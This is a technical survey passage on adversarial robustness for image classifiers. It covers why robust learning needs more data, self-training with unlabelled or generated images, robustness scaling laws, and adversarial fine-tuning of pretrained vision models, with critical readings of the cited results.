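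Suppose d is 1,000,000, every entry of θ* is 1, σ is 16 and ε is 0.25. After one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 16. New examples from class +1 score about 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 256,000, so the classifier misclassifies about one in 20,000. The attacker moves each feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 12.8 million, nearly all of it from noise, so the attack lowers the score by about 3.2 million and flips practically every prediction.

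After 20 training examples, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of only 3.6, and the attacker can subtract about 740,000 from the score. The remaining 260,000 is more than four standard deviations above zero, so robust accuracy is above 99.9%. Noise in the weights mostly cancels out in the score of an unaltered example, but an attacker can exploit all of it at once. If σ keeps growing in proportion to d^{1/4}, a problem with 100 times as many features needs about ten times as many examples.

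Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learner's expected robust error is close to one half, no better than guessing. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it describes how the requirement grows but doesn't give the number of images CIFAR-10 would need. The requirement also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value needs no more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning.

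Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem with a much larger gap. The label is an unknown function of many large features, and one tiny feature also gives it directly. An ordinary learner can rely on the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust learner has to learn the unknown function. The number of examples this takes grows exponentially with the number of features.

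CIFAR-10 partly resembles that problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance, and an ordinary network still reached 85% test accuracy on what remained. When they put back only the 16 strongest directions, ordinary accuracy was 86%, but certified robust accuracy was 35%, compared with 62% on the full images. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

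### Why the extra examples need no labels

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that unlabelled examples can fill the gap in the Gaussian problem. Their method, self-training, learns a first classifier from the labelled examples, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the unlabelled ones, and learns a final classifier from the pseudo-labelled examples.

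The problem is scaled so that n₀ labelled examples are enough for reasonable ordinary accuracy. For 99.9% robust accuracy, n₀ · 4ε²√(d/n₀) labelled examples are enough without unlabelled data. Self-training reaches the same robust accuracy with n₀ labelled examples and n₀ · 288ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones. Both constants come from upper bounds in the proofs, so self-training may not need 72 times as many examples.

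The proof works by splitting the final weights into signal and noise. If m is the number of unlabelled examples, ỹᵢ the pseudo-label of example i, yᵢ its true label and ξᵢ its noise, then

$$\hat{w} = \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde{y}_i y_i\Big)\,\theta^\star + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde{y}_i\, \xi_i$$

The number in the large brackets is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. If 80% are correct, it is 0.6. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore shrink the signal without changing its direction, and the noise term becomes negligible as m grows. In the example with a million features, a classifier built from one labelled example mislabels one in 20,000 new examples. It would nearly always label twenty unlabelled examples correctly, and averaging them would then give the same classifier as twenty labelled examples.

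Self-training needs more unlabelled examples when some of them are irrelevant. If a share α of the examples belongs to either class and the rest is pure noise, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α², so it quadruples when half the examples are irrelevant.

### Robust self-training on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues turned the proof into a procedure for neural networks, called robust self-training:

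1. Train a network on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label to every extra image.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, with a weight that controls how much the extra images count.

The first network only has to label unaltered images accurately, and adversarial training would reduce that accuracy. Carmon and colleagues used TRADES for the last step.

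The extra images were 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was originally selected. The network trained with them kept 62.5% accuracy under a PGD attack tuned against it at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 7.1 points more than the 55.4% that the published TRADES network kept under the same attack. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%, whereas adjusting the TRADES weight can't raise both accuracies at once. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

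In a second experiment, Carmon and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee of robustness instead of relying on attacks to measure it. They trained networks to give stable predictions under random noise, then classified each test image by a majority vote over many noisy copies. The extra images raised certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%. This budget is only a quarter of the one in the first experiment, but a stronger attack within it can't lower the certified accuracy.

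Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently developed a very similar method in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*. Their best version, UAT++, combines adversarial training on fixed pseudo-labels with a TRADES-like stability term. They tested it against 20-step FGSM and against MultiTargeted, a much stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, both with a budget of 8/255.

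| Training | Network depth | Extra images | Clean (%) | 20-step FGSM (%) | MultiTargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 34 | None | 87.08 | 52.93 | 47.10 |
| TRADES | 34 | None | 84.92 | 57.11 | 52.58 |
| UAT++ | 34 | 100,000 | 86.04 | 59.41 | 52.64 |
| UAT++ | 34 | 200,000 | 85.85 | 62.18 | 53.35 |
| UAT++ | 34 | 500,000 | 78.34 | 58.04 | 48.99 |
| UAT++ | 106 | 200,000 | 86.46 | 63.65 | 56.30 |

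With networks of the same depth, adding 200,000 images improved on TRADES by 5.07 points under the weaker attack but only 0.77 under the stronger one, MultiTargeted. The gain over plain adversarial training under MultiTargeted was 6.25 points. It's hard to say which baseline is fairer, because UAT++ uses parts of both methods. The paper's headline improvement of about 4 points compares a network of depth 106 with a TRADES network of depth 34, so part of it may come from the extra layers. Uesato and colleagues used the deeper network because smaller ones could no longer fit the enlarged training set.

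Carmon and colleagues also measured their 7.1-point gain with PGD and might have found a smaller one with MultiTargeted, so these results make the gain less certain. Their certified result suggests that at least some of it is real.

### Filtering, wrong labels and the mix

Most pictures in 80 Million Tiny Images show nothing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so both groups filtered them. Uesato and colleagues kept images whose web search terms matched the class names and ranked them by the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. Both groups removed near-copies of test images.

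When Uesato and colleagues went from 200,000 to 500,000 images, accuracy fell by 4.36 points under the MultiTargeted attack and by 7.51 points on clean images. They attributed the drop to the larger share of unsuitable images. Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 images from the same collection successfully, perhaps because their filter could reject images that fit none of the ten classes. The two groups also used different networks and losses, so the filter may not fully explain the difference.

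In a smaller experiment, unlabelled images from CIFAR-10 improved robustness more than unlabelled images from the web collection. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training reached about 32% robust accuracy under 20-step FGSM. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised that to 48.6% when they came from the web collection and to 54.1% when they came from CIFAR-10. Using the true labels for those CIFAR-10 images gave 55.5%, only 1.4 points more.

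Carmon and colleagues found the same thing on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images. It rose to 86.0% when they added 531,000 images with the labels removed and to 86.4% when they kept the labels.

Wrong pseudo-labels do surprisingly little harm to adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues replaced correct labels with random wrong ones, and robust accuracy stayed roughly flat until about 20% were wrong. With half of them wrong, it fell by less than 10 points and was still 8 points above the best baseline without extra images. A real classifier's mistakes are more systematic than random ones, but robust accuracy was also roughly flat for error rates between 7% and 23%. By contrast, ordinary training lost about 0.8 points of accuracy for every extra percentage point of these systematic errors.

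Uesato and colleagues think the extra images mainly teach the network to keep its prediction stable around each image. A cat image labelled "dog" is still useful for that. This also explains why few labels are enough. With 500,000 unlabelled images, Carmon and colleagues needed only 8,000 labelled ones to beat a network trained adversarially on all 50,000 labelled images.

Developers can give the extra images less weight than the original training images, which usually have more accurate labels and match the test set better. Stronger data augmentation does not provide the same benefit as new images. Carmon and colleagues tried two popular schemes, Cutout and AutoAugment, and found essentially no improvement in robustness.

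### Images from diffusion models

Many datasets have no large web collection of similar images, but a generative model can produce them. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which create an image by removing random noise step by step (some defences also use them at test time to clean attacked images). Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues showed that large generated datasets improve robustness in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Wang, Pang and colleagues improved it further with higher-quality images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), reaching 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

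TRADES requires a class for every training image. A generated image gets its class from a generator or classifier that was trained on human-labelled images, so even a network trained entirely on generated CIFAR-10 images still depends on the original labels.

Some pipelines also use outside data. Prach and Lampert describe a network with 78.1% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, the best of its type at the time. Its developers generated a million images and filtered them with a model trained on 940 million other images. Some of the network's robustness may come from those 940 million images, so it can't be compared fairly with methods that use only CIFAR-10.

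### Scaling laws

Prach and Lampert isolated the effect of dataset size by training certifiably robust networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained longer on the smaller subsets to keep total computation equal. Each time they doubled the number of images, certified robust accuracy rose by about 5 points at the same ℓ2 budget. Longer training on a fixed set helped much less. The trend continued with up to a million generated images added, but the gains eventually shrank for networks of fixed size.

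In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on much larger datasets, of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. Their seven generator settings had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

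They fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the fit determines the constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last one doesn't, so it sets a floor that only better images can lower. The fitted floor was 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a perfect generator.

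The fit also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, the number of weights and the number of images should each roughly triple. With images from the worst generator, most of the extra computation should go into a larger network.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the computation spent on it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the larger network.

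Their best network trained on 500 million samples and reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the highest published robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when the paper appeared. The training data contained one real image for every seven generated ones, so each of the 50,000 real images appeared more than 1,000 times. Another network trained only on generated images and reached 71.7% under AutoAttack. The two networks may differ in more than their data, so the 2-point difference doesn't measure what the real images add.

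The best result is about 20 points above the 53.1% accuracy of the original TRADES network under AutoAttack. Not all of that gain comes from the extra images, because the newer network is also much larger and its training recipe includes several other improvements. Bartoldson and colleagues didn't train the same network on CIFAR-10 alone for comparison.

Under the fitted formula, more scale would help only slowly, and robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. These figures are extrapolated far beyond anything they trained, so the plateau is much less certain than the trend within their experiments.

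### Perturbed images that no longer match their label

Accuracy under attack plateaus below 100% partly because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. A perturbation that fools an ordinary network usually looks like faint noise. A robust network ignores most of this noise, so an attacker has to change shapes and textures that people also use to recognize objects. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to make a horse look like something else.

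Bartoldson and colleagues checked the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object of the labelled class.

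A classifier that got every valid image right and no invalid ones would score 92.7% on the full test set. Excluding the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The team members averaged about 64% on the 2,629 images, about 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. If they had classified all the remaining test images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

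That agreement is weak evidence. Only three people from the research team were tested, and the attack targeted the network, so perturbations designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. The main finding is better supported, since hundreds of the perturbed pictures didn't look like their labelled class to most of the people who checked them. AutoAttack computes new perturbations for every model, so an evaluator would have to repeat the human check for each model.

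### More data without adversarial training

Large datasets improve robustness much less without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Several were CLIP-style models trained on image-text pairs from the web. The tests included colour changes, overlaid geometric masks, inserted objects, common image corruptions and artistic renderings. None used gradients or had a perturbation budget. The study measured attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change.

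Across the models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.16-point lower attack success rate. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in model size. By that estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the success rate by about 2 points. How the images were selected seemed to matter more than their number. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million curated images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and two models trained on about 155 times as many images did no better.

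This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results, because the models had no adversarial training and faced a different kind of attack. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so the fitted numbers describe a pattern among existing models, not the effect of adding data to one of them. Zimmerli and colleagues call for gradient-based attacks to test whether the trends hold. In Carmon and colleagues' ordinary self-training experiment, 500,000 extra images without adversarial training left robust accuracy at zero, which suggests that such attacks would also defeat the 36 models at the usual perturbation budget.

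## Adversarially fine-tuning a large pretrained model

Developers who need an image classifier usually download a network pretrained on a large set of photographs, replace its last layer with one for their own classes, and fine-tune it on their own images. Most downloadable networks had ordinary supervised training, often on the 1.28 million labelled photographs of the main ImageNet dataset. Few had adversarial training, which takes more computation. A developer who wants robustness has to fine-tune adversarially with either kind of network, so the practical question is whether adversarially pretrained weights give a better result.

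Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika argued in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) that pretraining can improve robustness. Later studies disagree about which kind of pretraining helps most. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much data the pretraining uses, how much of the network the developer retrains, and how quickly fine-tuning reaches its full perturbation budget.

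### Adversarial pretraining on a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, made adversarial pretraining affordable for networks with a billion weights. Their method, AdvXL, uses vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a unit called a token. Fewer tokens mean less computation, so AdvXL does most of its training on small images:

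1. Pretrain for a long time on images shrunk to 112×112 pixels, with a one-step PGD attack.
2. Fine-tune briefly on images of 224×224 pixels, with a three-step PGD attack.

On ImageNet, pretraining lasts 200 epochs and fine-tuning lasts 20. We can estimate the compute by counting a forward and backward pass as one unit on a full-size image and a quarter of a unit on a small one. Each attack step takes one pass, and the weight update takes another. Pretraining on small images with a one-step attack then takes 200 × 2 × ¼ = 100 units per training image, and fine-tuning on full-size images with a three-step attack takes 20 × 4 = 80. The total is 180 units, compared with 880 for training all 220 epochs on full-size images with the three-step attack.

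Wang, Li and colleagues changed one choice at a time for a mid-sized transformer trained on ImageNet. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD:

| Training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| Full-size images in pretraining | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| Three-step attack in pretraining | 71.8 | 52.5 |
| Hiding 75% of the patches instead of shrinking the image | 67.3 | 46.5 |
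| One-step attack in fine-tuning | 75.0 | 50.6 |
| No fine-tuning | 68.5 | 39.3 |

Using small images lowered robust accuracy by two points, and a stronger attack in pretraining didn't raise it. Leaving out the short second stage lowered it by 13.2 points. The two-stage schedule therefore doesn't make a network more robust than full-size training would, but it saves computation that the developer can use for a larger network and more images.

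Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains on them using a method based on CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar features. AdvXL keeps a trained text encoder fixed and trains only the image encoder. The attack perturbs each picture to make its features match the wrong captions, and AdvXL trains the image encoder to match the perturbed picture to the right one.

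The largest AdvXL network has about one billion weights and was trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. On 5,000 ImageNet test images, it reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Although it was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, it also beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained models by 14.2 points at an ℓ2 budget of 2 and by 12.9 points at an ℓ1 budget of 75.

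The largest networks in earlier work had about 200 million weights, and the leading ones trained on ImageNet. The record therefore combines a network about five times as large, a dataset up to a thousand times as large and a different training schedule. The single-choice experiments make the schedule an unlikely cause, but the headline comparison doesn't show how much of the 11.4 points came from network size and how much from data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law on CIFAR-10 in which the two should increase together, which suggests that both matter.

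### Training CLIP adversarially from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach to build ΔCLIP, a complete robust CLIP model. A CLIP model can classify images without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares the image's features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a panda", and picks the class whose text matches most closely.

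ΔCLIP's training uses the usual min-max objective, with CLIP's contrastive loss in place of the classification loss. The text encoder first trains on unperturbed data and then stays fixed. The image encoder trains adversarially in three stages, using images 112, 224 and 336 pixels wide and two, three and four PGD steps, respectively. Half of the captions came from the web and half from a captioning model.

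The table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's original CLIP and with TeCoA and FARE, two models produced by brief adversarial fine-tuning of the original CLIP on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renderings, ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to misclassify. Each cell gives percent accuracy on clean images, then under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

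| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 / 0 | 89.1 / 0 | 71.7 / 0 | 77.5 / 0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 / 42.5 | 74.4 / 41.9 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 19.8 / 3.0 |
| FARE | 70.8 / 35.4 | 80.2 / 40.7 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 23.7 / 2.6 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 / 60.0 | 91.3 / 81.5 | 63.3 / 42.9 | 46.1 / 21.6 |

ΔCLIP beat TeCoA under attack by 17.5 points on ImageNet and by 29.8 on ObjectNet. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to that dataset, and the wider gap on ObjectNet is consistent with this. But ΔCLIP is a larger network, takes larger images and was trained on about three times as many web images. The comparison therefore evaluates the complete recipe and can't isolate the benefit of training adversarially from the start.

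The paper also describes the loss in clean accuracy as little to none, which understates it. ΔCLIP is 31.4 points below the original CLIP on unaltered ImageNet-A images. Different training data may explain much of that gap, because an ordinary CLIP model trained on another web collection scored only 46.5%.

Another experiment by Wang, Xie and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the choice of starting weights. They connected each image encoder to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and then trained LLaVA adversarially. Training collapsed completely with an ordinary CLIP encoder, but it worked with ΔCLIP and improved robustness further.

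### When standard weights fail

Classifiers can have the same problem. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared six ways of fine-tuning a pretrained transformer. Two were full fine-tuning and linear probing, which trains only the new final layer. The other four train the final layer along with a small number of other weights:

- Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into each layer.
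- LoRA adds a trainable correction of low rank to some of the weight matrices.
- Bias tuning changes only the constants that each layer adds to its output.
- Visual prompt tuning (VPT) adds trainable tokens to the input of each layer.

They applied all six methods to two architectures on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects. They trained with seven-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested with ten-step PGD at the same budget. Adversarially pretrained ImageNet weights gave higher robust accuracy than standard ones in all 24 comparisons.

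The difference was largest for the lighter methods. From standard weights, none of them reached 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, and linear probing stayed below 5% on both datasets. Linear probing probably did so badly because it can't change the network's features. If a small perturbation can give a picture of a dog the features of a cat, no final layer can tell the two apart. The other light methods can change the features, but apparently not enough. Of the methods starting from standard weights, full fine-tuning did best. Starting from CLIP weights didn't help, although CLIP was trained on far more images than the ImageNet networks.

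Robust weights can also lose their advantage during fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned robust networks on unaltered images, so any remaining robustness had to come from pretraining. On Caltech-256, linear probing preserved at least 20 points more robust accuracy than any other method. They then compared these results with adversarial fine-tuning. For one architecture, adversarial fine-tuning contributed 99% of the final robust accuracy on Caltech-256 when the whole network was fine-tuned, compared with 13% for linear probing. Full fine-tuning had apparently replaced the robust features with new ones.

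A plausible cause is the new final layer, which starts with random weights and so sends unhelpful gradients into the pretrained layers early in training. Robust linear initialisation (RoLI) avoids this by adversarially training the final layer alone before fine-tuning more of the network. Compared with a random final layer, RoLI raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points over five datasets. The robustness gain is small for a ten-step PGD test. RoLI also requires robust pretrained weights, because adversarially training only the final layer fails on a standard network.

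### A benchmark of 40 pretrained networks

In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) tested many more networks than Hua and colleagues and found something different from Hua's results, which seem to show that robust pretraining is better. They fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks, with 5 to 90 million weights, on six small datasets: aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and satellite images. The training sets had between 1,020 and 6,922 images.

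The team trained each network with either plain adversarial training or TRADES, using a ten-step APGD attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They fine-tuned the whole network for 50 epochs, the whole network for five epochs, or only the final layer for 50 epochs. There were 1,440 configurations in total. The team tested each on unaltered images, on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, and under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75.

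The best configuration was a ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, pretrained with ordinary supervised learning on ImageNet-22k, which has more than ten times as many images as the standard ImageNet. Fine-tuned for 50 epochs with TRADES, it averaged 66% accuracy over all datasets and test conditions. The best adversarially pretrained network ranked ninth, with 55%. Convolutional networks were best on all six datasets.

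This comparison puts robust pretraining at a disadvantage, because all five adversarially pretrained networks trained only on the main ImageNet dataset. A fairer comparison uses standard networks with the same architecture and pretraining dataset. The table gives accuracy after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, averaged over the six datasets and five test conditions.

| Architecture | Standard, TRADES (%) | Robust, TRADES (%) | Standard, plain (%) | Robust, plain (%) |
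|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54.7 | 55.4 | 48.0 | 45.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 52.0 | 49.0 | 47.3 | 35.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6 | 32.8 | 26.3 | 39.3 |
| DeiT-Small | 22.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 | 37.2 |
| ViT-Base | 41.7 | 30.9 | 37.7 | 25.8 |

Neither robust nor standard pretraining was reliably better. Robust weights helped ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small, hurt ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-Base, and made little difference to ConvNeXt-Base. The top model's lead came mainly from its pretraining data. With TRADES, moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-22k raised ConvNeXt-Base from 54.7% to 66.0%. The training loss mattered about as much, since the same ImageNet-22k network reached only 53.3% with plain adversarial training.

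Two of the five test conditions in these averages involve no attacker, so the averages are not robust accuracies, and a network with high clean accuracy can rank well despite being less robust. The attacks were also probably weaker than those in a standard AutoAttack evaluation. According to the paper's appendix, the evaluation cycled through the perturbation types from one test image to the next, so each image seems to have faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. This would inflate every network's accuracy under attack, but it should distort the rankings less than the absolute numbers.

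Adversarially pretrained networks did best when fine-tuning was limited, taking the top three places both after five epochs and when only the final layer was trained. This agrees with Hua and colleagues. But the best averages in these two settings were only about 26% and 30%, so 50 epochs of full fine-tuning is the better choice for a developer who can run it.

CLIP pretraining also did better here than in Hua and colleagues' experiments. A ConvNeXt-Base with CLIP weights averaged 65%, just behind the best result, while a ViT-Base with CLIP weights averaged 43%. Hua and colleagues tested only transformers, so their negative result for CLIP may not apply to convolutional networks.

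Heuillet and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning a robust network with a different loss from the one used in pretraining, because the best robust configuration did so on five of the six datasets. But all five robust networks were pretrained with plain adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES. TRADES did better overall in the benchmark, which may fully explain the result.

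### Raising the budget gradually

The benchmark used the full perturbation budget from the first epoch. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) found that this can stop a standard network from learning the new task at all. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rises from the first epoch. With a fixed budget of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, about epoch 25 on the cars dataset and past epoch 30 on the aircraft dataset. Training lasted only 50 epochs, and final accuracy was lower when the delay was longer.

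Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and then raises the budget in a straight line. If ε_g is the target budget, the budget at epoch t is ε(t) = α(t)·ε_g, where, for T₁ < T₂,

$$\alpha(t) = \min\!\left(1,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\right)\right)$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37. With a target of 4/255, the network trains on unaltered images until epoch 12. At epoch 22, α is 10/25 = 0.4 and the budget is 1.6/255. From epoch 37 on, the network trains at the full 4/255.

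The following results are for ConvNeXt-Base with three sets of starting weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step APGD at 4/255, in percent.

| Starting weights | Budget in training | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard supervised | Fixed | 7.6 / 4.5 | 83.3 / 61.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 |
| Standard supervised | Scheduled | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 |
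| CLIP | Fixed | 3.1 / 2.5 | 61.8 / 42.1 | 2.8 / 1.6 |
| CLIP | Scheduled | 81.7 / 50.7 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| Adversarially pretrained | Fixed | 78.3 / 62.0 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 86.1 / 68.4 |
| Adversarially pretrained | Scheduled | 80.2 / 49.7 | 87.9 / 66.9 | 88.4 / 63.9 |

Scheduling the budget fixed the runs that had failed. On the cars dataset, it raised the CLIP network's robust accuracy from 1.6% to 74.1%, 5.7 points above the best result from adversarially pretrained weights. Adversarially pretrained weights were still better on the other two datasets, by 11.3 points on aircraft and 5.6 on Caltech-256, but scheduling lowered their robust accuracy on all three. A developer who has such weights for the right architecture should therefore probably start from them and keep the budget fixed. Standard weights with a scheduled budget are a usable alternative and occasionally do better.

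Across six standard networks and five datasets, scheduling the perturbation budget raised clean accuracy every time. A fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy than scheduling in 9 of the 30 cases at 4/255, and in two at 8/255, where fixed training mostly failed.

Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to compare models by expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

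$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon \, d\varepsilon$$

A model with accuracies of 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4/255 has an expected robustness of 60%, their average. Scheduling improved this measure in all 60 comparisons with standard networks. But expected robustness can rise while robustness at the full budget falls. For ConvNeXt-Base fine-tuned to classify dog breeds, scheduling raised expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2% but lowered robust accuracy at 4/255 from 31.6% to 26.3%. An attacker who can use the full budget has no reason to choose a smaller one at random, so robust accuracy at the full budget is the better measure of robustness to a deliberate attack.

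The large gains hold up under AutoAttack in the few cases where Ngnawé and colleagues ran it. For Swin, a vision transformer, at 4/255, scheduling raised AutoAttack accuracy from 3.3% to 31.4% on aircraft and from 29.9% to 42.0% on cars. The scheduled models' accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under APGD by only about a percentage point or less, so the schedule doesn't seem to work by hiding gradients.

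### Switching abruptly from ordinary to adversarial training

The gradual increase matters as much as the ordinary training that comes before it. Ngnawé and colleagues varied T₁ and T₂ for Swin on the cars dataset, with a target of 4/255:

| Ordinary training ends (T₁) | Full budget begins (T₂) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2 | 31.9 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 | 40.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2 | 29.5 |
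| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7 | 43.2 |

Switching straight to the full budget at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned, and the network didn't recover. Reaching the full budget by epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy than the standard setting of 12 and 37, but 3.6 points less clean accuracy.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, nevertheless recommend an abrupt switch. Their method, adversarial evolution training, trains a network on unaltered images for a set number of epochs and then switches to standard adversarial training. They report that, compared with adversarial training throughout, it achieves similar or better robustness and higher clean accuracy with 8–25% less computation. The saving comes from skipping the attack in the early epochs. With a ten-step attack, an adversarial epoch takes about eleven times as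 much computation as an epoch on unaltered images, so replacing 20 of 100 adversarial epochs would save about 18%.

The two findings may be compatible, because Wang, Liu and colleagues train from scratch, while Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained network on a few thousand images. A network trained from scratch has no pretrained features to lose, and it usually has more images to help it recover after the switch. In preliminary tests, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that gradually strengthening the attack often improved clean accuracy but gave no consistent gain in robustness. Results from training from scratch are therefore a poor guide to how a schedule will work in fine-tuning.

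### Transfer without more adversarial training

Adversarial fine-tuning requires new attacks for each new task. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that in a simple setting one round of adversarial pretraining can be enough. The transformer learns each new task from N labelled examples placed in its input before the example to classify, and its weights never change. The attacker may perturb only the example to classify.

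Each example has d features and a label y of +1 or −1, and is generated as

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

The mean μ and covariance Σ are the same for every task. Only the rotation U changes, so each task hides the same pattern in different directions. The attacker may move x by a Euclidean distance of at most ε√d. In this setting, the most robust classifier possible predicts the sign of ⟨Uw, x⟩, with

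$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \tau\,\|w\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

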